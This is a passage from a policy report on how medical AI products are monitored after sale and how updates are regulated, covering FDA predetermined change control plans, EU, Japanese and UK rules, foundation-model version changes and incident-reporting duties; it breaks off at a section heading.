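Many hospitals have not taken even the first step of testing models locally. Nong and colleagues (*Health Affairs*, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and most of these hospitals got them from their electronic records supplier. Of the hospitals that used models, 61% had tested a model's accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested for bias. These figures probably overstate how many hospitals monitor their models, because a hospital that tested a model only once, before launch, could still answer yes.

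Hospitals were more likely to evaluate their models if they had built some themselves, belonged to a larger system or had high profit margins. Hospitals that don't evaluate their models therefore often have the least money and expertise. Their patients may also differ most from those in the developer's data, which would make local evaluation most important for them.

A July 2025 survey by France's public hospital federation found that 65% of the 110 participating hospitals already used AI in routine work. The French guide cites this figure as a reason for its recommendations. The figure does not show how many of those hospitals monitored their AI, but certification inspectors may now be able to find out.

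Radiologists and other experts interviewed for Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) called for standards and resources to let users monitor performance in a structured way. They also suggested that each site test a product on the site's own past cases before using it, and compare the outputs with what clinicians had diagnosed and done.

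### Local, shared or central monitoring

In December 2025, the American Hospital Association (AHA), which represents nearly 5,000 hospitals and other health care organisations, sent a letter responding to the FDA's request for comments on measuring how AI devices perform in real use. According to 24x7, the AHA wants closer monitoring of high-risk devices and lighter rules for the rest. It also warns that small, rural and safety-net hospitals (those that treat many poor or uninsured patients) may lack the staff to manage complex AI.

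Risk tiers make sense, since a hospital with 20 systems can't study them all equally. But the association also asked the FDA to leave out decision support software that the law doesn't count as a device. This would exempt some of the tools with the weakest evidence, possibly including some sepsis models, because of their legal category rather than the harm they could do. A hospital would do better to set its own priorities by how much a tool's errors could harm patients.

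The Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank wary of heavy regulation, proposes a cheaper central scheme. Its *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (2025) argues that FDA review before sale can't catch unpredictable behaviour that appears only later. For devices that are both unpredictable and risky, it suggests that developers periodically retest them on existing test data, and that registries combine results from many health systems without exposing patients' data or trade secrets.

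Retesting on the same data would show whether an update had made the software worse. It can't detect drift, because the test cases don't change as the patients do. Protection against drift would therefore depend mostly on the registries, which are also the more expensive half of the proposal.

Hospitals, shared registries and central bodies can each do monitoring work that the others can't do well. Only the hospital can see that a data feed has broken or that staff have stopped looking at the alerts. A shared registry can detect a moderate decline in weeks instead of months, and can show whether the problem affects one hospital or all of them. A central body can set common definitions, compare competing products and order a correction. A sensible minimum for a small hospital would be to log versions, chart its inputs and alerts, report failures, and send its outcomes to a registry that analyzes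 them statistically.

### Who should pay?

Finding out what happened to patients takes the most work. If a hospital needs outcomes for 250 patients a month to find ten cases, reviewing the notes at five minutes per patient takes about 21 hours a month. Doing this for 20 systems would take more than 400 hours a month, or nearly three full-time posts. Automatic extraction from records could greatly reduce this time, but someone has to build it and check that it works.

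There is a good case for charging developers for the shared part of monitoring. They earn money from each installation, they can spread the cost over all their customers, and they are responsible for faulty updates. Including monitoring in the price would also show buyers more of what a system costs. But a developer that pays for the analysis and carries it out has a reason to choose definitions that flatter its system, so an independent body should hold the data and publish the results. Developers could pay that body a fixed fee per installation that doesn't depend on its findings.

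Hospitals should probably pay for local monitoring, because they choose the settings and benefit from catching problems early. But this could force small hospitals to either drop useful systems or use them unmonitored. The American Hospital Association (AHA) has asked federal agencies to consider training, technical help and funding. Hospitals would gain if someone else paid, but they have a point, because small hospitals don't have enough cases to detect changes in performance, however much effort they make.

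Regulators have so far made more progress on planning oversight than on funding it. The FDA plans to finalise its guidance on AI-enabled devices over the coming year and to draft advice on generative AI (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). In *Sharp focus*, Harvey (2026) observes that the UK, the EU and the US all shifted oversight of medical AI towards monitoring in real-world use during 2026, and argues that patients will benefit only if regulators enforce the monitoring and someone funds it. Otherwise, regulators may accept less evidence before sale in return for monitoring that never takes place.

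## Which changes may developers make without new approval?

In the United States, a developer may release a significant update without a new application only if the FDA has already authorised a plan that covers it. About one in twenty recently authorised AI devices has such a plan. Japan has had a similar scheme since 2020. The EU's AI Act contains an exception for planned changes, but it doesn't apply to medical devices yet, and the UK is still reforming its rules.

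### The ordinary US rule

Before changing a device cleared through 510(k), a developer must decide whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or is a major change to the intended use. If so, it must file a new 510(k) and wait for clearance. The rule is stricter for devices with premarket approval, where any change that affects safety or effectiveness generally needs a supplementary application. Developers can make smaller changes without new approval and record them in their own files.

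Retraining often counts as a significant change because it can alter the output for any patient. The FDA aims to decide most 510(k) applications within 90 days, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. A developer that retrains its model every three months could still be waiting for one clearance when the next version is ready.

Companies generally lock their models after authorisation, leaving them unchanged, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing adaptive medical AI. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* (Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues, 2026) describes the same practice in Europe and attributes it to the cost and paperwork of a new assessment. Locking a model prevents faulty updates but also keeps it from adapting when patients or scanners change.

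### The three parts of a change plan

Developers can release changes without another application if the changes are covered by a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has reviewed and authorised together with the device. The FDA proposed these plans in 2019, and Congress gave them a legal basis in 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts, and the August 2025 reissue keeps them. The guidance is not binding.

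The *description of modifications* lists each planned change, the reason for it and the performance it should achieve. It also specifies how often updates will come, whether they install automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same version. The *modification protocol* describes how the developer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance, and release it. In the *impact assessment*, the developer weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, both individually and together.

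The FDA recommends a short list of specific changes that the developer can test. Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, adding compatible machines or a few new inputs, and improving performance for a subgroup of the patients already covered.

### What a plan cannot cover

A plan can't change a device's intended use, and a 510(k) device must stay substantially equivalent to its predicate. With few exceptions, the FDA also expects the device to keep the same indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for.

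The FDA illustrates these limits with hypothetical products. In one example, a developer retrains a monitor that detects when an intensive care patient becomes unstable, and finds that the new version can also predict instability. The developer can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan had no method for testing predictions. In another, a skin lesion tool may run on new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications. Adding support for a heat-sensing camera or releasing a version for patients to use themselves would require a new submission.

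The FDA will consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, but suggests that developers set clear limits on how far the software can change. If a developer can't resolve the agency's objections to a plan, the developer can withdraw it and still get the device authorised. Changing an authorised plan usually requires a new submission.

If an update fails its test, the developer must record the failure and may not release the update. It may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan, as might happen with corrupted image files. A developer that departs from the protocol, for instance by using a different method to establish the true diagnosis, will probably need a new submission. Releasing the update anyway would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" under US law, and the FDA could seize it or seek a court order.

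### A worked example

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a product checks chest X-rays for misplaced feeding tubes and moves suspicious images up the radiologist's queue. Its developer wants to retrain it and make it work with more X-ray machines. The FDA's example uses letters as placeholders for performance figures, so the numbers and other details in this version of the plan are illustrative.

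| Part of the plan | Content |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the model and add X-ray machines from two more manufacturers. The patients and purpose stay the same. Staff release updates manually to all hospitals, at most twice a year. |
| Modification protocol: data | Collect X-rays from the new machines at ten hospitals. Use seven hospitals for training and keep the other three for testing. Two radiologists label each image, and a third settles disagreements. |
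| Modification protocol: retraining | Retrain the image model only. Leave the software that orders the queue unchanged. |
| Modification protocol: testing | On the new machines, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity must be above 85%. On the old machines, sensitivity may be at most three points below the original version's. Specificity has its own limits. |
| Modification protocol: release | Update the instructions, track missed tubes by machine type, and keep the previous version ready to reinstall. |
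| Impact assessment | More hospitals can use the tool, but retraining on new machines could make it worse on old ones. The separate test on old machines addresses this risk. The developer also assesses the combined effect of retraining and new machines. |

Suppose the X-rays from the three test hospitals include 200 misplaced tubes. To pass on the new machines, the software has to find at least 180 of them (90%), because a sensitivity measured on 200 cases is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. Software with a true sensitivity of only 85% would have about a 3% chance of passing. The test would also reject some good updates, since software with a true sensitivity of 92% would fail about one time in eight.

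These odds hold only if the developer keeps the test set separate from development. If the developer tried ten retrained versions on the same 200 X-rays and released whichever one passed, the chance that a version with 85% sensitivity would pass could rise to about one in four. The FDA therefore asks developers who reuse test data how they will avoid fitting their models too closely to it.

### How developers use the plans

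Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, found plans for 43 (5.4%) of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, the earliest from the third quarter of 2023. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek and colleagues called this low use a possible missed opportunity and could not identify what was preventing developers from using the plans more.

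Some developers may lack a predetermined change control plan partly because the FDA did not finalise its guidance on these plans until December 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* identified 34 radiology AI devices with plans, 22 of which the FDA cleared in 2025. Other developers may have no significant updates in mind, so writing a plan would be wasted effort.

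Most of the radiology plans covered retraining, compatibility with more equipment, or improvements to the algorithm. These are the modest changes the FDA intended the plans to allow, and there is little sign that developers are using plans to turn their products into something different.

The public can see only part of each plan. Dabek and colleagues found a list of changes in 90% of the public records, a modification protocol in 83% and an impact assessment in 72%. But a summary can mention a protocol without giving the pass marks. In the radiology review, the summaries averaged 5 out of 8 for completeness, and some scored 0. The reviewers found little or nothing about continuous monitoring or how much drift would trigger retraining.

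Even finding out whether a device has a plan can be difficult. For nine of the 34 radiology devices, the FDA's database didn't match the device's own summary. The confidential plans may be much more detailed than the public versions, which can omit trade secrets, but that doesn't help a hospital that wants to know how much worse an update could perform before the developer would have to withhold it.

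### A real update: Fibresolve

Fibresolve analyses CT scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change plan. Its developer, IMVARIA, then built a second version that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these are missing, the software uses the first version.

Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, report the company's test of both versions on the same 300 patients, none of whom were in the training data:

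| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Patients without the disease correctly identified | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

The versions disagreed about ten patients, and these figures imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. The improvement is too small to rule out chance, but the plan did not require an improvement. Version 2 had to meet the original targets of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and to be "non-inferior" to version 1 with a margin of ten percentage points, and it did both comfortably.

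The ten-point margin is generous, because losing ten points from a sensitivity of 41% would mean missing about a quarter of the patients whom version 1 identified. Given the uncertainty in this study, an update with a measured fall of about five points would still have passed the non-inferiority test, although it might have failed the original targets. The company based the margin on the statistical uncertainty in version 1's results, not on how many extra missed diagnoses doctors would accept.

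Reusing the same patients made the comparison precise and saved the cost of a new study. But the company already knew how version 1 had performed on them, and the scans came from collections dating from 2005 to 2018. The test therefore shows that the update probably did no harm on those patients, but it gives much weaker evidence about patients and scanners in 2026. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that the test was not a new independent validation.

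### Planned changes in the EU, Japan and the UK

| | How a planned change can avoid a new approval | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | The FDA authorises the plan with the device | In law since 2022 |
| EU AI Act | A change planned at the first assessment is not a substantial modification | In law, but applies to medical devices from August 2028 |
| EU device law | The developer would submit a plan with its application | Proposed in December 2025, under negotiation |
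| Japan | The regulator confirms a plan, and the developer gives notice of each change | In force since September 2020 |
| United Kingdom | Joint principles with the US and Canada describe change plans | Principles from 2023; wider reform accepted in October 2026 |

Article 3(23) of the AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the developer did not plan for in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after such a change. For systems that keep learning in use, it exempts changes that the developer defined in advance and included in the technical documentation.

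*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the advance description must be. A developer might write "periodic retraining on new data" and hope it covers almost anything. Substantial modification also has no direct equivalent in EU device law, which relies on notified bodies and developers' quality systems to control changes. A developer could therefore describe a change in advance under the AI Act and still need its notified body to approve it under device law.

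The Commission's proposed revision of device law would reduce this mismatch by introducing change plans there too. As of late August 2026, the European Parliament's public health committee had produced a draft report, but the revision was not yet law. Freyer and colleagues, who include an employee of the device maker Philips, welcome the plans but consider them a partial solution. A plan covers only changes that the developer can foresee when applying for approval, which is often impossible for a new kind of product. Citing US experience, Freyer and colleagues also argue that a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. They want EU guidance on the evidence and monitoring needed for changes outside a plan.

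If a developer couldn't predict what an update would do, the regulator couldn't have assessed its risks in advance either. The developer's inability to foresee a change is a limitation, but it is also a good reason for someone outside the company to look at the change.

Under Japan's scheme, IDATEN (Improvement Design within Approval for Timely Evaluation and Notice), a developer notifies the regulator before making a planned change, whereas an American developer generally only documents the change in its own quality system. Advance notice gives the regulator a record of when each version came into use, which would help it link a cluster of incident reports to an update.

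In the UK, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare advised the government on a new framework. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and devices, published the commission's 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026 (MHRA, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). The government accepted all of them on 6 October (Robinson, *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, 2026). This acceptance commits ministers to a direction, but developers can't rely on it until regulations or official guidance put the recommendations into practice.

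HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the Commission's call for evidence drew 761 responses, and that 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. People who answer such calls are more likely than others to want change, so this is weak evidence of wider opinion. The regulator's AI Airlock programme also shared its findings with the Commission, including that the thresholds in change plans should reflect what matters clinically. Fibresolve's ten-point margin might not meet that standard.

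### Faster improvement or gradual decline?

Waiting for approval can harm patients. Suppose an update would raise a system's sensitivity from 85% to 90%, the hospitals using it see 10,000 cases a year between them, and a new clearance takes five months. During the wait, the old version would miss about 200 patients whom the new one would have caught.

A bad update can do just as much damage. If it lowered sensitivity from 85% to 80%, the hospitals would miss about 200 more patients in five months. A registry that received every hospital's outcomes could detect the drop in under two weeks, but a small hospital monitoring alone could take years. Change plans are therefore much safer when someone pools a product's results across hospitals, and a regulator could reasonably require pooled monitoring as a condition of authorising a plan.

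Small losses can also add up over several updates. Suppose a plan allows each version's sensitivity to be up to three percentage points lower than the previous version's. Five updates that each lose two points would all pass, but sensitivity would fall from 90% to 80% and the number of missed patients would double. If each version were compared with the original instead, the second update would fail because the total loss would be four points.

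Under the FDA guidance, developers should test each new version against both the original and the most recent version, and the impact assessment should cover the cumulative effect of all the changes. The FDA also compares a competitor's new device with the predicate device as it was before any changes under the predicate's plan, so an unreviewed update doesn't immediately become the standard for other products.

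These are good safeguards, but the developer itself runs the tests, decides whether the update has passed and keeps the records. The impact assessment is a forecast, because the developer writes it before any of the updates exist. When the developer next applies for a change outside the plan, it has to summarise the earlier updates, but the FDA does not intend to review again whether they were adequate.

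An update can also stay within its limits and still make clinicians' work harder. If specificity falls from 90% to 87%, the system produces 117 false alerts instead of 90 for every 900 patients without the condition, which gives staff 30% more false alerts to check. Limits on sensitivity and specificity should therefore account for how many alerts staff can handle.

Retesting on old data can't detect drift. The FDA asks developers how they will keep their data relevant, and a plan can specify an amount of drift that triggers retraining. But a plan mostly permits updates rather than requiring them. A developer that never uses its plan hasn't broken it, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a product with a plan will be fixed when its performance falls.

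Local updates involve the hardest trade-off. The FDA allows plans in which different hospitals receive different versions, and gives the example of ventilator software retrained for particular sites. Local versions could suit each hospital's patients and equipment better than any single national version. But if every hospital has its own version, pooled results no longer show whether any one version has become worse.

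## Who answers for changes in a general-purpose model inside a medical product?

Under the approach the FDA has outlined, the company that sells a medical product answers for it, even when another company has changed the model inside it. But the seller may not know about the change. The FDA asked for comments on this problem in August 2026 and has not yet proposed a rule.

### The supply chain

A clinical product built on a foundation model usually depends on at least three organisations. The supplier trains the general-purpose model and often runs it on its own computers or a cloud company's. The clinical developer adds instructions (prompts), medical reference material for the model to use, and safeguards that block unsuitable questions or answers. The hospital connects the product to its patient records and decides who uses it.

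Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists refusal behaviour, content policies, output format and version control among the things a supplier's model can influence. The effects in this table are invented examples for an assistant that drafts replies to patients' questions about their medicines.

| Who makes the change | What changes | Possible effect |
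|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model | The assistant suggests a routine appointment for symptoms that used to prompt an emergency visit |
| Model supplier | Refusal policy | It stops answering questions about opioid doses |
| Model supplier | Output format | Software that copies the dose from the answer finds an empty field |
| Model supplier | Available versions | The developer has to switch versions by the supplier's deadline |
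| Clinical developer | Prompts, reference material or safeguards | Replies follow a newer guideline but omit a warning |
| Hospital | Connected records | The assistant no longer sees the patient's allergies |

A supplier may have a good reason for changing its model. For example, it might restrict answers about opioids to protect the general public, without considering that a pharmacist needs the same information. Staff would notice if the model refused to answer, but they would be less likely to notice if its replies stopped mentioning a drug interaction.

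In the US, the developer ordinarily decides whether a change is significant enough to require a new application. This works only if the developer knows about the change, and developers often know little about a supplier's model. According to Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, one of the concerns the FDA raised in 2024 was developers' limited access to information about such a model's architecture, training and data.

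Product design can limit the damage from a model change. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, as a conversational system built around a fixed protocol. A new language model could still misinterpret a patient's answer, but it couldn't change the protocol. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such products cleared, counts UpDoc as a language-model device, but a US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September 2026 that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI. Innolitics and the spokesperson may be using different definitions.

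### Fixing a version

A developer can ask its supplier for one named version of the model instead of whichever is newest, a practice called version pinning. Pinning prevents the supplier from replacing the model without warning, gives the hospital a version number to log, and lets the developer test a new version before switching.

Even when the model is pinned, the supplier may still change the filters that check questions going in and answers coming out, unless the contract covers those filters. A pinned model can also give different answers to the same question. Any faults it has will remain, and its medical knowledge will go out of date unless the developer supplies newer material.

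Pinning also ends when the supplier withdraws the version. Suppose the supplier gives three months' notice, the developer needs two months to test the replacement, and the change requires a new 510(k) clearance. Even if the FDA met its 90-day target, the developer would lose the old version about two months before the new product was cleared. It would then have to suspend the product or release an uncleared change. Before building the product, a developer therefore needs to agree with the supplier on how long the old version will stay available after a replacement is released, allowing enough time for testing and clearance.

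### How to compare two versions

The most informative test is to run the old and new versions on the same cases, as the 2026 studies of Epic's sepsis model and Fibresolve did. A developer whose product uses a foundation model can do this only while the supplier keeps both versions available.

The physician trials described earlier used GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5.1, but they also used different cases and different physicians, so their scores can't show what would happen if a hospital product switched from one of these models to another.

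An average can also hide new errors. Suppose the old version answers 900 of 1,000 test cases correctly and the new one answers 910. The new version might have corrected 50 old errors and introduced 40 new ones. The net gain of ten could easily be due to chance. If the new errors include missed heart attacks, the new version may be more dangerous than the old one. Clinicians should therefore read the cases that only the new version got wrong before the developer releases it.

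Repeated testing could also reveal changes that a supplier hasn't announced. In October 2024, Innolitics published questions to the FDA, including whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to catch a cloud company changing a model unexpectedly. Such a test can reveal a change much sooner than patients' outcomes can, because the developer already knows the right answers.

But a total score may not move enough to reveal a change in the model. If a model normally makes ten errors in 200 test cases and a new refusal policy adds three, the total of 13 looks like ordinary variation. Comparing each answer with the previous night's would show the three new refusals.

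### The FDA's discussion paper

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, published on 18 August 2026, is a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and the FDA did not address whether it already has the legal authority to carry out the ideas in it. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the ideas for reviewing devices before sale fit existing processes, but the ideas for monitoring them afterwards may need new powers.

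Formal policy could take a long time. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA issued a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and that the main guidance came years later. In the meantime, policy developed through individual decisions, and the first change plans appeared in 2020.

**The risk scheme** has two axes. One is how independently the software acts, in four steps: it provides information, directs someone towards an action, acts under a clinician's supervision, or acts alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives several of the FDA's examples:

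| Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|
| Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency department |
| Prescribing antibiotics alone for confirmed strep throat | Starting orders for clot-dissolving drugs alone for a stroke |

Software that only provides advice can rank as high-risk. The FDA would judge how strongly an answer directs the user by the answer's substance, so adding "talk to your doctor" would not necessarily lower the risk. It would also consider how a conversation might develop, since a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. Sending too many people to hospital also counts as an error.

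Under this scheme, a model update that gives more specific advice could move a product towards the higher-risk end, even if the product's developer has changed neither the software nor the advertised purpose.

Covington notes that the FDA hasn't specified how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes. The grid also doesn't determine which products count as devices. A hospital could therefore use the same foundation model in a regulated advice tool and an unregulated note-writing assistant, and one update could affect both.

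**Competency-based evaluation** is modeled on the way doctors qualify. A chatbot can't be tested on every possible question, just as medical students aren't tested on every patient they might meet. The FDA suggests starting with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test cases, and then confirming the results in more realistic conditions. The developer would test the finished product as the hospital will use it, because good results from the foundation model alone don't show that the prompts and safeguards work.

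The FDA lists ten elements that benchmarks could cover, including recognising emergencies, expressing uncertainty, calculating doses, staying within the product's purpose, and performing consistently when someone rewords a question. Refusing too often would count as a failure, so such a benchmark could catch a supplier's new refusal policy. The experts who grade the answers, or any language model that does so, should be independent of both the clinical developer and the model supplier.

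Confirmation could take five forms, in rising order of rigour:

1. Test the product on real patient data from the past.
2. Run it silently alongside normal care.
3. Have trained actors play patients.
4. Ask clinicians to judge its answers on real cases.
5. Run a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

Not every product would need a prospective study. Lenz sees little difference between this scheme and the verification and validation that device makers already do. She also notes that the scheme doesn't first establish how a developer should define acceptable performance for a product whose answers vary.

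After the model, prompts or safeguards are updated, the developer could repeat the original benchmarks and compare the scores. A predetermined change control plan might cover some updates, but a developer can't easily describe a model that another company hasn't built yet. The FDA asks separately about changes initiated by the model supplier.

### Less certainty before sale, more monitoring afterwards

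The FDA is also considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" when a developer commits to stronger monitoring after sale. The developer might rerun its benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether other AI systems could do some of this work, and recognises that someone would have to evaluate those systems too.

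Innolitics strongly supports the idea, arguing that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while continuous monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells its services to device companies, so it benefits from cheaper routes to market, but its argument about versions is good because evidence about a model the supplier has withdrawn is of little use in judging its replacement.

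Replacing testing before sale with monitoring afterward would expose patients to errors while the evidence accumulates. Suppose a product gives 50,000 answers a month and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Clinicians who review 500 random answers have a 39% chance of seeing a dangerous one, while patients or staff receive about 50. Testing 500 cases before sale has the same chance of finding the problem without putting anyone at risk. Monitoring is necessary for products whose models change, but it is a poor replacement for testing where an error could kill someone. Relying on monitoring makes more sense for low-risk advice, provided the developer can withdraw the product quickly.

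The FDA has suggested similar exchanges for other devices. Lenz cites earlier guidance that allowed data collected after sale to answer remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to accept this. A current pilot called TEMPO goes further. According to MedTech Dive, it lets participating companies sell their devices without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

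### What the comments ask for

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that patients, health care providers and device companies all took part.

Provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. Their reason, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, is that the companies are best equipped to evaluate their own tools. This argument is strong for model updates, since a hospital can't test a version it doesn't know about, but weaker for local problems, such as a missing connection to the allergy record. The groups' demand also doesn't settle how the clinical developer and the model supplier should divide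 the work. The American Medical Association's *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine* calls for risk-based oversight that protects patients while supporting responsible innovation.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) supports the two-axis scheme but wants objective criteria and worked examples, so that companies classify similar products the same way. It warns that sharp boundaries would encourage companies to design products around the categories instead of the risk. It also objects to treating products for patients as automatically riskier. The FDA is concerned that patients often can't check an answer. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens next, since information for discussion at a later appointment is safer than advice to change a dose immediately.

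The Chamber would replace broad claims of "competency" with tests of specific tasks. This would make versions easier to compare. A developer could report, for example, that an update had improved medication advice but worsened recognition of emergencies, changes that a single competency score could hide.

In response to an earlier FDA request, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association argued that locked models may carry lower risk and not require monitoring after sale, MedTech Dive reported. It said software that updates itself might need specific controls. A supplier's model doesn't fit neatly into either group because each version may be locked, yet the supplier can replace it without the device maker doing anything. The trade association AdvaMed argued that the FDA's existing powers were sufficient for generative AI, while the American College of Radiology wanted the agency to update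 its routes to market (Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*).

Individual companies seem less worried about the lack of guidance. The chief executive of Aidoc, which makes radiology AI, told MedTech Dive that specific guidance would be helpful but not critical. UpDoc's chief executive praised the discussion paper and warned that without FDA leadership, companies could face a patchwork of rules.

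The Chamber's comment draws on feedback from foundation-model providers, device makers and health systems, so it includes model companies' interests. These groups don't all want the same thing when a model changes. Keeping an old version running costs the supplier money, but withdrawing it early creates extra work for the device maker and the hospital.

The policy director of Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that the group wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions, whether or not companies market them for health. Such oversight would extend to people who ask a general-purpose chatbot medical questions directly, with no clinical developer or hospital in between.

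### Would a master file oblige anyone to announce a change?

A master file is a confidential file that one company gives the FDA to use when reviewing another company's product. A lawyer interviewed by MedTech Dive compares it to the arrangement for drug capsules, in which the capsule maker can keep its recipe secret from the drug company while the FDA checks it.

For foundation models, the FDA suggests a voluntary file covering the model's architecture, training data, known failures, safeguards and performance in different patient groups. The file could also describe the available audit logs and what the supplier has promised about notifying others of updates. With the supplier's permission, several clinical developers could refer to the same file, which would save work and give reviewers information that the developers don't have. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use,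 and each developer would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

As the FDA describes it, the file would not require anyone to announce a change. A supplier could decline to submit a file, or submit one without promising to give notice. Even if it promised 60 days' notice, the clinical developer might never see that promise because the file is confidential. The FDA could refuse to rely on the file in future applications, but that wouldn't warn hospitals already using the product. The agency recognises that suppliers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful.

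US drug regulation has a stronger rule. The holder of a drug master file must notify every company authorised to refer to the file when its contents change. A similar duty for foundation models would help, but it would need to cover changes to refusal policies and filters as well as new versions, and it would still not apply to suppliers that never submitted such a file.

For now, a developer can get an enforceable promise through its contract with the supplier. Hall Render recommends that companies review their contracts for update notices, version control, audit rights and incident response. A large developer may be able to negotiate these terms, while a small one may have to accept whatever the supplier offers.

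The FDA could strengthen the small developer's position by authorising higher-risk products only when the applicant can show that it will get notice of a new version and time to test it. A supplier that wanted medical customers would then have a commercial reason to agree. The legal requirement would fall on the device company, which the FDA already regulates, but the discussion paper leaves open whether current law allows the agency to impose it.

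## Who must be told when an algorithm changes or fails?

Developers must tell regulators, usually within days or weeks, about serious harm and about corrections they make to remove a health risk. Hospitals should hear about a dangerous fault, but US and EU law generally doesn't entitle them to advance notice of an ordinary update. Patients sometimes have a right to know that AI contributed to their care, but they are less likely to hear that the software was later found to be faulty.

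### Reports to regulators

Most reporting duties start from harm, or the possibility of harm, and not from a change in the software.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse-event reports | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctioned in a way that probably would if it happened again | Developer to the FDA | 30 days, or 5 working days if the public needs urgent protection |
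| US hospital reports | A device may have contributed to a death or serious injury | Hospital to the developer, and to the FDA for deaths | 10 working days |
| US correction reports | The developer corrects or removes a product to reduce a health risk | Developer to the FDA | 10 working days |
| EU device vigilance | An incident led, or could have led, to death or a serious decline in someone's health | Developer to a national authority | 15 days, 10 for a death or unexpected serious decline, 2 for a serious public health threat |
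| AI Act, Article 73 | For medical devices, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights | Developer to a national authority | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread breach |

Great Britain has had reporting deadlines similar to those in the EU's device rules since June 2025. In the US, the reporting duty for hospitals doesn't extend to doctors' offices, and hospitals may choose whether to report a malfunction that hurt nobody.

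An update that only improves a working product triggers none of these reports, so the FDA may not know when a developer released a particular version under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Japan's regulator, by contrast, receives notice of each planned change.

Article 73 of the AI Act covers deaths and serious harm to health from high-risk AI, but its scope is much narrower for medical devices because device law already covers those harms. If software began to miss more skin cancers in patients with dark skin, the developer might have to report the harm under device law and the discrimination under the AI Act, possibly to different authorities. Article 73 also bars developers from altering a system in a way that could hide the cause of an incident while they investigate it, unless they inform the authorities first. A quick software fix can easily do this by overwriting the faulty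 version. For medical devices, these duties start in August 2028.

### When does a wrong output count as an incident?

US rules define a malfunction as a product's failure to meet its performance specifications or to perform as intended. Software with 85% sensitivity misses about 15 cancers in every 100 even when it works as designed, so one missed cancer isn't obviously a malfunction. The developer may still have to report the missed cancer if the delay in treatment seriously injured the patient. But someone has to connect the injury to the software, and a radiologist who also missed the tumour may see the error as their own.

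EU device law is clearer on this point. It defines an incident to include a deterioration in a device's performance, and harm can be indirect, as when a doctor acts on a wrong result. Developers must also report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance of benefit and risk. This is the closest either system comes to a duty to report drift. However, the developer chooses the statistical method and observation period, and can count only the false alarms and missed cases that hospitals report.

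### Notices to hospitals about planned updates

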